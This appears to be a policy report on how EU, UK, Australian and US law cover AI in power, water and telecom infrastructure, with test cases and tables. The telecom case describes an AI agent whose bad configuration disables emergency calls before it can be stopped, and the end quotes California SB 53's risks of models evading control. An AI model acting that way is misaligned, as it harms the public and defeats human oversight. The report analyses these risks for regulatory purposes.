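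The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 12, 2025, to amend the 2018 regulations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* explains that the bill would extend the regulations to data centers, companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, designated critical suppliers and "large load controllers." Large load controllers are companies that can remotely turn large amounts of electricity demand up or down. A company whose AI runs home batteries for many households could be one. American federal grid standards, by contrast, mostly exclude equipment on local electricity networks.

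The bill would also raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The House of Lords debated whether executives should be personally liable, as they can be under NIS2, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

The bill was still before Parliament in late October 2026. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how "AI cyber security incidents" happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set the details later. An important one is whether an accidental AI failure counts as a cybersecurity incident.

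ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until around 2028. For now, British operators have to follow the 2018 rules.

### Australia's risk management program

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators of many of the asset classes it lists, including electricity and water, to adopt and follow a written risk management program. They must identify each hazard that poses a material risk to the asset. As far as is reasonably practicable, they must also reduce or remove that risk and limit the damage if the hazard occurs.

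This duty covers an AI controller that keeps running but behaves erratically, because the Act counts harm to an asset's reliability. The detailed 2023 rules also treat accidental manipulation of a critical component as a material risk.

Those rules group hazards under four headings: cyber and information security, personnel, supply chains, and physical and natural hazards. An AI controller that misreads a dirty sensor doesn't clearly fit any of them. The cyber rules mainly concern people who misuse computer systems or gain control of them without permission, and the supply-chain rules cover disruption that starts with a supplier. But the Act's general duty covers each material hazard, so an operator should not leave one out because it is hard to classify.

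Each year the operator's board must approve a report on the program, which the operator then sends to the government. The report states whether the program is up to date and whether a hazard had a significant effect on the asset, but the operator doesn't normally send the program itself. Under amendments made in 2024, the regulator can order an operator to fix a seriously deficient program. This power is stronger than the American law on water utilities, but the regulator still has to find out that a program is deficient.

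### When is a wrong answer an incident?

CER and NIS2 define "incident" differently. CER's definition depends on disruption to an essential service, while NIS2 covers any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that computer systems provide. Both directives define risk as the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, so the definition of an incident also determines which risks a company must manage.

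CER therefore does not require anyone to show that a computer system failed, and a poor prediction that cuts off customers counts as much as a storm or a hack. NIS2 also describes its approach as "all-hazards," but it protects only computer systems and their surroundings. One of its recitals, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives theft and fire as examples of hazards, but these physical events still have to affect the data or the systems.

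For AI, much depends on the word "integrity," which NIS2 does not define. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines it as accuracy and completeness. Under that definition, false readings from a dirty sensor lack integrity, and a badly wrong forecast arguably does too. American federal information security law instead ties integrity to protection against improper modification or destruction. Under that law's definition, the integrity of the forecast in the shared grid forecast case was intact, because nobody altered it.

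The 2018 British regulations are narrower still. They define security as the ability to resist "any action" that compromises data or services, whereas NIS2 refers to "any event." A court could read "action" broadly, especially since the regulations define an incident as an event. But the word suggests that someone did something, so it fits poorly when an AI model fails in weather unlike any in its training data.

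The breadth of an all-hazards duty can also be a weakness. A company can list "failure of automated systems" as one line in a long assessment and analyse it no further, and a regulator without AI specialists may accept that. Cybersecurity duties are easier to check because an inspector can see whether a company has backups or uses strong logins. A regulator that wants an all-hazards duty to work for AI would have to ask specific questions, such as what the equipment does when the model produces a wrong output with high confidence.

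### The forecast and dosing cases

In the shared grid forecast case, CER gives European regulators the best argument. The grid operators are likely to be critical entities, and blackouts that last through the night would disrupt an essential service. A careful risk assessment should therefore cover a badly wrong next-day forecast in extreme cold, and the resilience plan should include a response, such as a second forecast or larger reserves.

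An operator might not discover that its neighbors use the same model. CER requires a company to assess its dependence on essential services from *other* sectors, and a neighboring grid is in the same sector. The general duty to consider cross-border risks should cover this dependence, but an operator could easily miss it. Governments are better placed to notice, because CER requires them to consult one another about critical entities whose infrastructure is physically connected across borders. They could ask all three grid operators who supplies their forecasts.

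NIS2 and the British regulations are much less certain to apply, because the model was available, nobody tampered with it and it ran as designed. In Australia, an operator would probably have to treat a serious forecasting error as a hazard to the reliability of its assets, though it could argue that a failure in record cold was too unlikely to be a material risk.

The utility in the water dosing case would normally be too small for any of these general laws to apply. The table therefore uses a hypothetical plant that is run by the same controller, serves 300,000 people and is subject to each law.

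| Law | Shared grid forecast | Water dosing at a large plant |
|---|---|---|
| CER Directive | Probably covered, as a risk to the power supply | Covered, as a risk to the drinking water supply |
| NIS2 Directive | Arguable; depends on the meaning of "integrity" | Probably covered, because the sensor data is false |
| British 2018 regulations | Probably not covered | Arguable; no one acted against the system |
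| Australian 2018 Act | Probably covered, if the risk is material | Covered, as a risk to the plant's reliability |

Even where a law covers the case, it does not prescribe the safeguard that would have prevented the injuries, a separate device that limits the dose. Under CER or the Australian Act, a regulator could reasonably argue that the operator should have installed one. Under NIS2, the regulator would have to argue that the device is a cybersecurity measure, which would be hard to justify.

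Public health law might help the original small town more. The EU's 2020 drinking water directive requires most water suppliers, including many small ones, to assess and manage the risks in their supply systems, with a first deadline of January 2029. Because the directive is about safe water, these duties don't depend on whether the controller's mistake counts as a cyber incident.

### Do these duties change what operators do?

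There is some limited evidence that the British regulations have led operators to improve. A government review in 2022 found that just over half of operators had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since the regulations took effect in 2018. This is a modest result after four years, and some of those operators would probably have improved anyway.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed 1,350 organizations for a 2024 report on security spending. They spent 9 percent of their information technology budgets on security, nearly two percentage points more than two years earlier. The approach of NIS2 and the growth in cyber attacks could both explain the increase, and the survey could not separate their effects. Neither study measured whether essential services failed less often as a result, or whether operators became better at handling errors by automated systems. It is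 too early to judge CER, since many operators have yet to complete their first assessment.

When the European Commission proposed NIS2 in 2020, it expected newly covered companies to raise their spending on information security by up to 22 percent in the first few years. Such costs are hardest on small companies. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a British MP supported the bill in principle but asked ministers to keep reporting duties for small businesses as light as possible.

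The other common complaint is that the laws overlap. A European water company may answer to one authority for resilience, another for cybersecurity and a third for water quality, and some of its AI tools may also come under the EU AI Act. CER partly addresses this by letting companies reuse assessments and plans they have already written for other laws.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed further simplification in a package that would, among other things, let companies report incidents under several laws through one channel. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025), an annotated copy of CER, marks the proposed changes. In January 2026 the Commission also proposed amendments meant to make NIS2 clearer, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*.

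Most of this simplification concerns paperwork, and operators could use the time saved to test their equipment. Exempting more small companies would be riskier, because a small utility is less likely to employ anyone who can check an AI controller.

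## Which rules apply to AI used inside infrastructure?

The general duties on operators apply whatever equipment they use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the AI itself. It classes some AI in infrastructure as "high-risk" and puts duties on both the company that supplies the system and the operator that uses it. Those duties begin in December 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent, so American operators rely mostly on voluntary guidance, though a few states have passed their own laws.

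### The EU's three conditions

The AI Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including employment, policing and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry covers AI that the supplier intends as a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, an AI system falls into this category only if it meets all three of these conditions:

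- it works as a safety component
- it helps to run one of the listed services
- the operator is one that its government has identified as a critical entity under the CER Directive

The Commission reads "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. It can do this by detecting danger or a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to ignore, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that does one of these things. Tools that only inform staff, organize work or improve efficiency don't count, and neither does AI used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission also wants suppliers to consider whether a separate backup would prevent the harm anyway.

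Some of the listed services are broader than their names suggest. Water includes wastewater, and digital infrastructure includes telecom networks, cloud services and data centers. Electricity includes storage and companies that pool many customers' demand, but not the specifically nuclear parts of a nuclear plant. Oil and hydrogen are not on the list. AI in trains, aircraft and some other regulated products can be high-risk under a different part of the Act.

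The condition about critical entities narrows the category considerably. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out, the same AI system falls outside the category when its operator isn't a critical entity. A court could decide that the Commission has added a requirement that lawmakers left out. The AI Act borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from the CER Directive, and that definition doesn't depend on whether a government has identified the operator as critical.

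In practice, a supplier may also not know which of its customers are critical entities. The Commission answers that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, and that operators can demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their status. A national grid company could insist on this, but a small town's waterworks has much less bargaining power, and its supplier would have little reason to offer compliance.

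A supplier can also exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure by definition does more than that.

### Which tools are in and which are out

The Commission gives examples for each service, including these:

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
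|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand where separate systems handle safety; cybersecurity monitoring; warning a control room of likely outages |
| Water | Sensing water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance where separate safety systems keep working |
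| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centers | Predicting network load; optimizing the network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; translating between control rooms and drivers | Analyzing traffic flow without changing the signals |

Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. Software that spots anomalies on the grid is high-risk if it helps staff decide about a shutdown, but not if it warns them of a coming outage. The Commission reasons that the warning is one precaution among several and only gives the control room more options, but the same could be said of most anomaly detection. A prediction about sewage can be high-risk while a prediction about electricity is not. A translation tool counts as a safety component, although its link to physical damage is fairly remote.

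The Commission's treatment of human involvement is also confusing. Its general explanation states that human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Yet when the Commission excludes several electricity tools, its reasons include that a human checks the output. A supplier could easily conclude that adding a human supervisor to the product description will help keep a system out of the category.

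### Can an excluded forecast contribute to a blackout?

One of the Commission's examples is an AI system, supervised by a person, that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid, perhaps for 15-minute intervals. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead grid staff and electricity traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. It nevertheless excludes the system because there is no "direct link between the system and potential harm."

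The Commission reads the category narrowly mainly because the AI Act is built on product safety law, which looks at what a component does to protect people. It also wants to keep the rules proportionate and avoid burdening most AI in these sectors. This concern is reasonable, because many things can contribute to a blackout, including a poor weather forecast or a badly timed maintenance schedule, and a category that included them all would cover much of the software a grid company owns. The Commission adds that other systems handle the core safety functions in the case of ordinary demand forecasting.

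The trouble with this argument is that protecting the grid is different from supplying people with electricity. In the shared grid forecast case, the rotating blackouts protect the grid and no equipment is damaged, but people still go without power in freezing weather. The Commission itself says that the infrastructure category exists because failures could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt economic and social activity. A test based on whether equipment is physically intact fits that purpose poorly.

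Since the Commission published its draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, has also amended the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimization or efficiency does not qualify. But AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" count as safety components whatever their purpose.

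SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that a test based on consequences can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. A system that forecasts electricity demand is a likely example. Its purpose is to help schedule power plants efficiently, but a large enough error during a record cold spell could put lives at risk.

The supplier could still raise two objections to this argument. The first is that the model in the test case ran as designed, so it didn't fail or malfunction. That seems a weak defense, because a forecast that is wrong by thousands of megawatts has failed at its only purpose. The second, stronger objection is that a bad forecast doesn't endanger anyone while the operator has reserves and can buy power from its neighbors. This may well be true when only one operator uses the model, but it is much less so when its neighbors use it too.

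According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new paragraphs on optimization and malfunction apply only from August 2028, eight months after the infrastructure duties begin. Until then, a regulator could probably rely on the main definition, which already refers to components whose failure endangers people or property.

The Commission closed its consultation on the draft guidelines on June 23, 2026. It does not appear to have adopted a final version, and its help site for the AI Act still refers to draft guidelines. The final version will have to address the amended definition, and it won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

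### What high-risk status requires

Most of the duties fall on the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. For a high-risk system, it must:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test the system
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended use
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- tell operators how accurate the system is and where its limits lie
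- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyber attacks
- run a quality management system, and monitor the product after sale

Providers of infrastructure AI generally assess their own compliance, without an outside inspection before sale, and must report serious incidents. The operator, or deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

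These duties suit AI failures much better than cybersecurity rules do. Representative data should include severe cold if the supplier sells a forecast for use in winter. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, such as a dirty sensor on a dosing controller, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. The Act doesn't expressly require a supplier to consider what happens when several neighboring operators rely on the same model, although a thorough risk assessment should cover this.

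An operator can become a provider without intending to. If it changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk, the provider's duties pass to the operator. A utility that adapts a chatbot model to supervise its safety equipment would take on these duties.

### Sixteen more months, and longer for older systems

The infrastructure duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendments also moved the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the amendments, with 174 abstentions.

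The official reason for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. A system that meets an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

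The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a system sold before December 2, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they are not modified. Whether a city-owned water company counts as a public authority may depend on how it is set up.

This exemption makes sense for a simple controller that does the same thing for twenty years. It is harder to defend for AI that could stay in a control room just as long without anyone having to test it against the new requirements. The exemption also gives operators a reason to buy systems early and delay improving them. Forecasting models need regular retraining as demand changes, and it is unclear how much retraining amounts to a significant change in design. If regulators count minor retraining as a significant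 change, operators may keep an outdated model to avoid the paperwork.

### The American risk assessments

The United States began by studying the risks of AI. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in that sector, and required them to repeat the assessment every year. CISA suggested three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. All four test cases could fall under the third category, so the assessments covered more than the usual concern with attackers.

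GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, compared 17 risk assessments with six basic steps for assessing and reducing risk. None of the assessments, which covered each of the 16 sectors and one subsector, completed all six steps.

| Step | What the auditors found in the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | All 17 fully |
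| Identify possible risks | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify precautions | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match precautions to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment addressed how likely its risks were, so there was usually no way to tell which failures deserved more attention. The precautions included backup systems and kill switches, but most agencies did not say which risks these addressed. One agency wrote that several strategies existed for keeping networks reliable but didn't name any.

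The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and a lack of data. The Department of Homeland Security's template also did not require estimates of likelihood. GAO's criticism is fair, but a better template would not have solved the whole problem, because hardly any data exist on how often AI fails in a control room. Making up a percentage might have been worse than leaving the likelihood blank. The agencies could still have ranked the failures by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to stop.

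The second round of assessments was due in January 2025, and the department had promised further guidance by the end of March. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, ending its requirement for annual assessments. The order had bound federal agencies and never required utilities to change how they used AI.

### Voluntary guidance

The Department of Homeland Security published a framework in November 2024 that divides responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, operators, governments and civil society. It recommends that operators account for AI in their cybersecurity, be open about how they use AI to serve the public, and monitor how systems perform and share the results with developers. In the water dosing case, a vendor that heard about one dirty sensor could warn every other town with the same controller. But the framework is voluntary, and operators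 face no penalty for not sharing their results.

In their 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners advise operators to ask suppliers where their products contain AI, and warn against leaving safety decisions to large language models. The guidance is not binding, so an operator that ignored it would break no rule unless another law or a contract required the same thing.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. It is planning a version for critical infrastructure, called a profile, which would also be voluntary. Such documents can gain some force indirectly when a state law, an insurer or a customer's contract refers to them.

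### Montana and other states

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the few American statutes that cover AI used to control infrastructure. The act mainly restricts the state, which may limit people's private use of computers and AI only when doing so is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

The same act requires the operator of a critical infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy when a critical AI system wholly or partly controls the facility. The policy must consider NIST's framework or another recognized standard. A plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements is enough. The bill's original title referred to shutting down AI-controlled infrastructure, but lawmakers settled on the written policy.

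This law is binding but not demanding. The operator doesn't have to write the policy until after it deploys the system, so the AI can be running before anyone has written down what could go wrong. When writing the policy, the operator only has to consider the recognized standards and doesn't have to adopt any particular safeguard. The law's advantage over most federal security rules is that it applies based on what the AI controls, whether or not anyone attacks it.

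Other states have mostly placed duties on their own agencies. A 2024 California law directs the state's emergency services office to analyze threats that generative AI could pose to infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties. New York goes further by ordering utilities to list their uses of AI. If those lists include suppliers, the regulator could see which utilities depend on the same one, though a list doesn't make any system safer.

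| Measure | Binding on operators? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | Yes, and on suppliers | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| European Commission's guidelines | No | Draft |
| US sector risk assessments | No, only on federal agencies | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| Homeland Security framework | No | Published in 2024 |
| CISA and allies' OT guidance | No | Published in 2025 |
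| NIST infrastructure profile | No | Planned |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes, in Montana | In force |

### How far should new rules go?

American proposals differ over how many systems to cover and how soon to act. In their December 2026 agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies already know a good deal about introducing risky technology into critical systems, and should quickly apply that knowledge before AI becomes too expensive or impractical to remove. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments and for businesses. They also believe that current investment in AI can cover the cost of making it more resilient.

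The case for making rules early is strong, because an operator pays much less to design a manual fallback into a new control room than to add one ten years later, after the experienced staff have retired. But early rules could focus too narrowly on today's products. A requirement to keep equipment working without AI would probably stay useful as technology changes, whereas detailed rules about a particular kind of model might not.

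MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, recommended a more selective approach in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023). It argued that AI and infrastructure are both far too broad to protect everywhere at once, so precautions should go first to the AI whose disruption would do the most damage to national critical functions, such as supplying water. Regulators with few AI specialists would have to set priorities in a similar way.

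But a ranking depends on good information, and GAO found that federal agencies had not managed to produce a ranking. Ranking each system separately would also put a small town's dosing controller near the bottom, even if 500 towns use the same controller. Because MITRE's paper is about cybersecurity, a list based on its principles might also leave out a model that nobody would attack but that could still fail badly by itself.

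In a 2024 paper for the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center that generally favors free markets, Matthew Mittelsteadt objected to using "critical infrastructure" as the trigger for AI rules. The 16 American sectors are so broad that such a rule would cover even office software. He wanted policymakers to narrow the concept first, so that regulation would target the systems that matter. Broad rules could also reduce safety by discouraging a utility from buying software that would detect a failing transformer.

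The EU has in effect tried a version of targeted regulation, and its experience suggests that narrowing the rules is difficult. The Commission limited its high-risk category by service, operator and function, which probably excludes a forecast that three national grids depend on. Mercatus is right that the sector list is a poor trigger for regulation. A better trigger might be the combined effect on everyone who relies on a system if it were lost or misused, but regulators could only apply that test if suppliers or operators had to tell them who uses which systems. Such a disclosure duty would cost companies much less than the full set of high-risk requirements, and it would provide the data needed for MITRE's approach.

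### The rules applied to three test cases

Under the draft guidelines, the shared forecasting model would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk category, since its purpose is efficiency and the grid has separate protection. A regulator could reasonably argue that the amended law covers the model because of the consequences of a wrong forecast. If that argument failed, the supplier would have no high-risk duties under the AI Act. The grid operators would still have duties under the CER Directive, but they might not have access to the model's test results.

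In the United States, no federal AI rule would apply to the forecast. Montana's law probably wouldn't either, because a forecast that staff use to schedule power plants doesn't control a facility in the ordinary sense. Montana's law could apply if the operator's software started plants automatically based on the forecast.

The AI in the water dosing case looks much more like a safety component. A wrong dose could injure people directly, which should satisfy the test based on malfunction. At a large European waterworks with critical-entity status, a new controller would probably be high-risk from December 2027. The supplier would have to deal with foreseeable sensor faults and tell the waterworks about the system's limits. The small utility in the original case would have none of this protection under the Commission's reading, because its government is unlikely to have identified it as critical.

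A separate device that limits the dose might take even the large plant's controller out of the high-risk category, since the Commission wants suppliers to take backups into account. That would be sensible, because a mechanical limit is easier to test than an AI model, and avoiding high-risk duties could persuade waterworks to install one. In Montana, the small utility would have to write a risk management policy if its plant and controller met the law's definitions, but the policy would not have to include a dose limit.

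Telecom networks are on the EU's list, and a national carrier could well be a critical entity, so the telecom agent case depends on whether the agent is a safety component. The agent's job is to keep traffic flowing, and the Commission puts network optimization outside that category. The bad configuration also doesn't physically damage any routers. But it makes emergency calls fail across the country for a day, and someone who can't call an ambulance may die. Under the amended definition, a regulator could argue that such a malfunction endangers health and safety. The carrier would reply that the danger comes from the emergency rather than the network.

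If the regulator won, the company would need people with the authority and the means to stop the agent. They would have only four minutes to notice the mistake. After that, an emergency stop that depends on the same network would be useless, so the supplier and the carrier would have to provide another way in or make the agent wait for approval. CISA's guidance on keeping people in control offers American carriers similar advice, but no federal AI rule requires them to follow it.

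## Does the law reach the companies that supply the AI?

In most cases the law reaches an AI supplier only through its customers. American law regulates the utility and leaves it to negotiate with its AI supplier. The EU regulates some suppliers directly, mostly because they run cloud services, and Britain plans to let regulators designate suppliers for direct regulation. The EU and California also have laws on the developers of the most powerful models, but those laws mainly address dangerous capabilities rather than failures such as a botched software update.

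### What an operator can't do for itself

A utility that rents a hosted model sends data to the supplier and gets answers back. It can compare the answers with its own records, but it usually can't examine the model or its training data. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version after the utility has tested the old one. Switching suppliers is slow because staff have to test the new product from the beginning, and it may achieve little if both suppliers' products use the same underlying model.

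That is quite likely, because only a few companies build foundation models, the large, general-purpose models that others build their products on. *The Invisible Backbone*, the August 2026 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation behind the proposal for an AI sector, cites a NIST warning that such an "algorithmic monoculture" can make systems more likely to fail together.

Each operator knows only about its own contract with the AI supplier. The supplier may be the only one with a full list of its customers, but infrastructure law rarely requires it to consider what happens if they all lose access to the model on the same day.

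### Duties that work through contracts

CIP-013, the NERC standard on supply chains, requires grid companies to have a written plan for managing cybersecurity risks when they buy products or services for high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must address six matters with vendors:

- notice of security incidents that the vendor identifies
- cooperation in responding to those incidents
- notice when the vendor's staff should lose access
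- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software is genuine and unaltered
- controls on the vendor's remote access

The standard binds the grid company, not the vendor. It expressly excludes the actual terms of the contract and whether the vendor keeps to them. If a vendor won't cooperate, the company has to protect itself some other way. Alrich (2021), who writes about the grid's security standards, quotes NERC's suggestion that a company whose vendor doesn't report incidents could monitor public warnings instead. These warnings help with flaws in widely used programs, but they rarely cover a forecasting model that has become less accurate.

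In Order No. 912, FERC (2025) gave NERC until March 2027 to submit stronger rules. Under these rules, companies will have to reassess their vendors periodically, and repeat a risk assessment if too much time passes before they install what they bought. If a reassessment reveals a problem, the company will have to at least document and track it, but it won't have to renegotiate the contract.

FERC had also proposed that companies check whether the information from their vendors was complete and accurate. It dropped this proposal after public power utilities said they have little influence over vendors. Trade associations added that finding a new vendor or renegotiating a contract is often not feasible. Amazon Web Services, itself a large vendor, supported the proposal and suggested relying on existing third-party certifications.

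Several participants in a FERC workshop preferred a shared library of vendor information. Such a library would suit AI well, because every grid company that uses a forecasting model could rely on a single test of how it performs in extreme cold. But FERC was concerned with tampering and malicious software, not accuracy.

The rules also assume that the operator keeps what it buys. In guidance on the revised standard, NERC (2026) explains that an operator no longer has to reassess a vendor that has gone out of business, though the vendor's products remain subject to the standard. An installed relay will keep working after its manufacturer closes, but a hosted model may become unavailable when its supplier does.

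CIP-013 would do little in the hosted model outage. Forecasting demand and planning repairs probably fall outside the standard because errors in them take more than 15 minutes to do harm, although alarm sorting might be covered. The vendor has to give notice of security incidents, but a faulty update usually isn't one. American water and telecom companies have no comparable federal standard for their suppliers.

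The supply-chain clause of the EU's NIS2 Directive covers many more industries. Companies must consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities, the overall quality of its products and how securely it develops them. A power company could reasonably conclude that it should ask how its supplier tests updates and keep a fallback in case an update fails. However, the clause covers only direct suppliers, and a company that buys alarm software may never deal with the developer of the AI model the software relies on. NIS2 also lets EU governments jointly assess critical supply chains. This is a better way to find a model that dozens of operators share, but governments must choose to assess the supply chain that includes it.

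### Europe's cloud rules

NIS2 also applies directly to cloud providers, data centers and companies that manage other organizations' computer systems. A business that sells access to a hosted model probably counts as a cloud provider, since the directive's recitals mention software delivered as a service. It would then have to plan for disruptions, and a regulator could inspect it. Detailed EU rules from 2024 also require cloud companies to assess changes to their systems before making them, and to test those changes where the risk justifies it.

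NIS2 fits the hosted model outage better than any other general infrastructure law now in force. A regulator could ask the supplier why it didn't catch the faulty update, and why restoring the previous version took two days. The supplier answers mostly to the country where it has its main European establishment. For many American technology companies that is Ireland, which still had no law implementing NIS2 in August 2026.

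The cloud rules protect the security and availability of the service, so they are less useful when a model stays online but gives bad advice, as in the shared grid forecast case.

### Britain's designated suppliers

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate an individual company as a critical supplier when disruption at that company could significantly affect an essential or digital service (DLA Piper, *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront*, 2026). The supplier would then have its own security and reporting duties.

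This test depends on the effects of a failure, not on the supplier's technical category. A British regulator could apply it to the hosted model in the test case, perhaps without deciding whether the model is a cloud service. But the bill as introduced covers only companies that supply a regulated operator directly, so it might not cover a developer whose model reaches the operator through another vendor's product. Each regulator also oversees particular sectors, so the energy regulator might know that a few power companies use the model but never learn how many water companies depend on it.

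The bill would separately regulate managed service providers. According to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*, these companies manage a customer's information technology on an ongoing basis under contract and connect to the customer's systems. A company that runs an AI agent inside a carrier's network might qualify, but one that only supplies forecasts to a utility on request probably wouldn't.

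None of this is law yet. Final approval is likely in early 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*.

### How the EU supervises suppliers to banks

EU financial regulators supervise technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial companies must keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to their regulators. The regulators combine the registers to see which suppliers many companies depend on. They then designate the most important ones, based on how much harm a large failure would do, how heavily important functions rely on the supplier and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

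The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly a developer of AI models. An EU supervisor can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. If a company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the supervisor can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. These fines do not apply to rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of a company's service.

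When a service supports an important function, the banks must also have a contract that lets them inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. The plan must account for a decline in the service's quality as well as its complete failure, so it should cover a model that stays online but becomes unreliable.

An equivalent law for power, water and telecommunications would have helped a good deal in the hosted model outage. Regulators would have known in advance that dozens of operators used one model, and each operator would have had to plan for working without it. Such a law would be harder to run for infrastructure, because a small waterworks has much less money for contract lawyers than a bank. It is also too early to know whether supervision makes failures at the designated companies rarer. But the register is probably worth copying even without the rest, because regulators could use it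 to see which suppliers need attention.

### Laws on the most powerful models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Their developers must explain the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build them into products. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a similar group of developers.

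| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who has the most duties | Anyone offering such a model in the EU | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and attack | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model |
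| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose AI models that could spread widely and have a significant impact. An outage of a hosted model doesn't fit this definition well, because the harm comes from losing the model and would be much the same if the model were simpler. A regulator could reply that the definition mentions the models' reach, and that the recitals give disruption of critical sectors as an example of systemic risk. But the voluntary code that helps developers comply singles out four risks for particular attention: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that follows the code will probably spend little time on whether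 a utility can cope without the model.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers. A developer must consider foreseeable and material risks that its model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
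- carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

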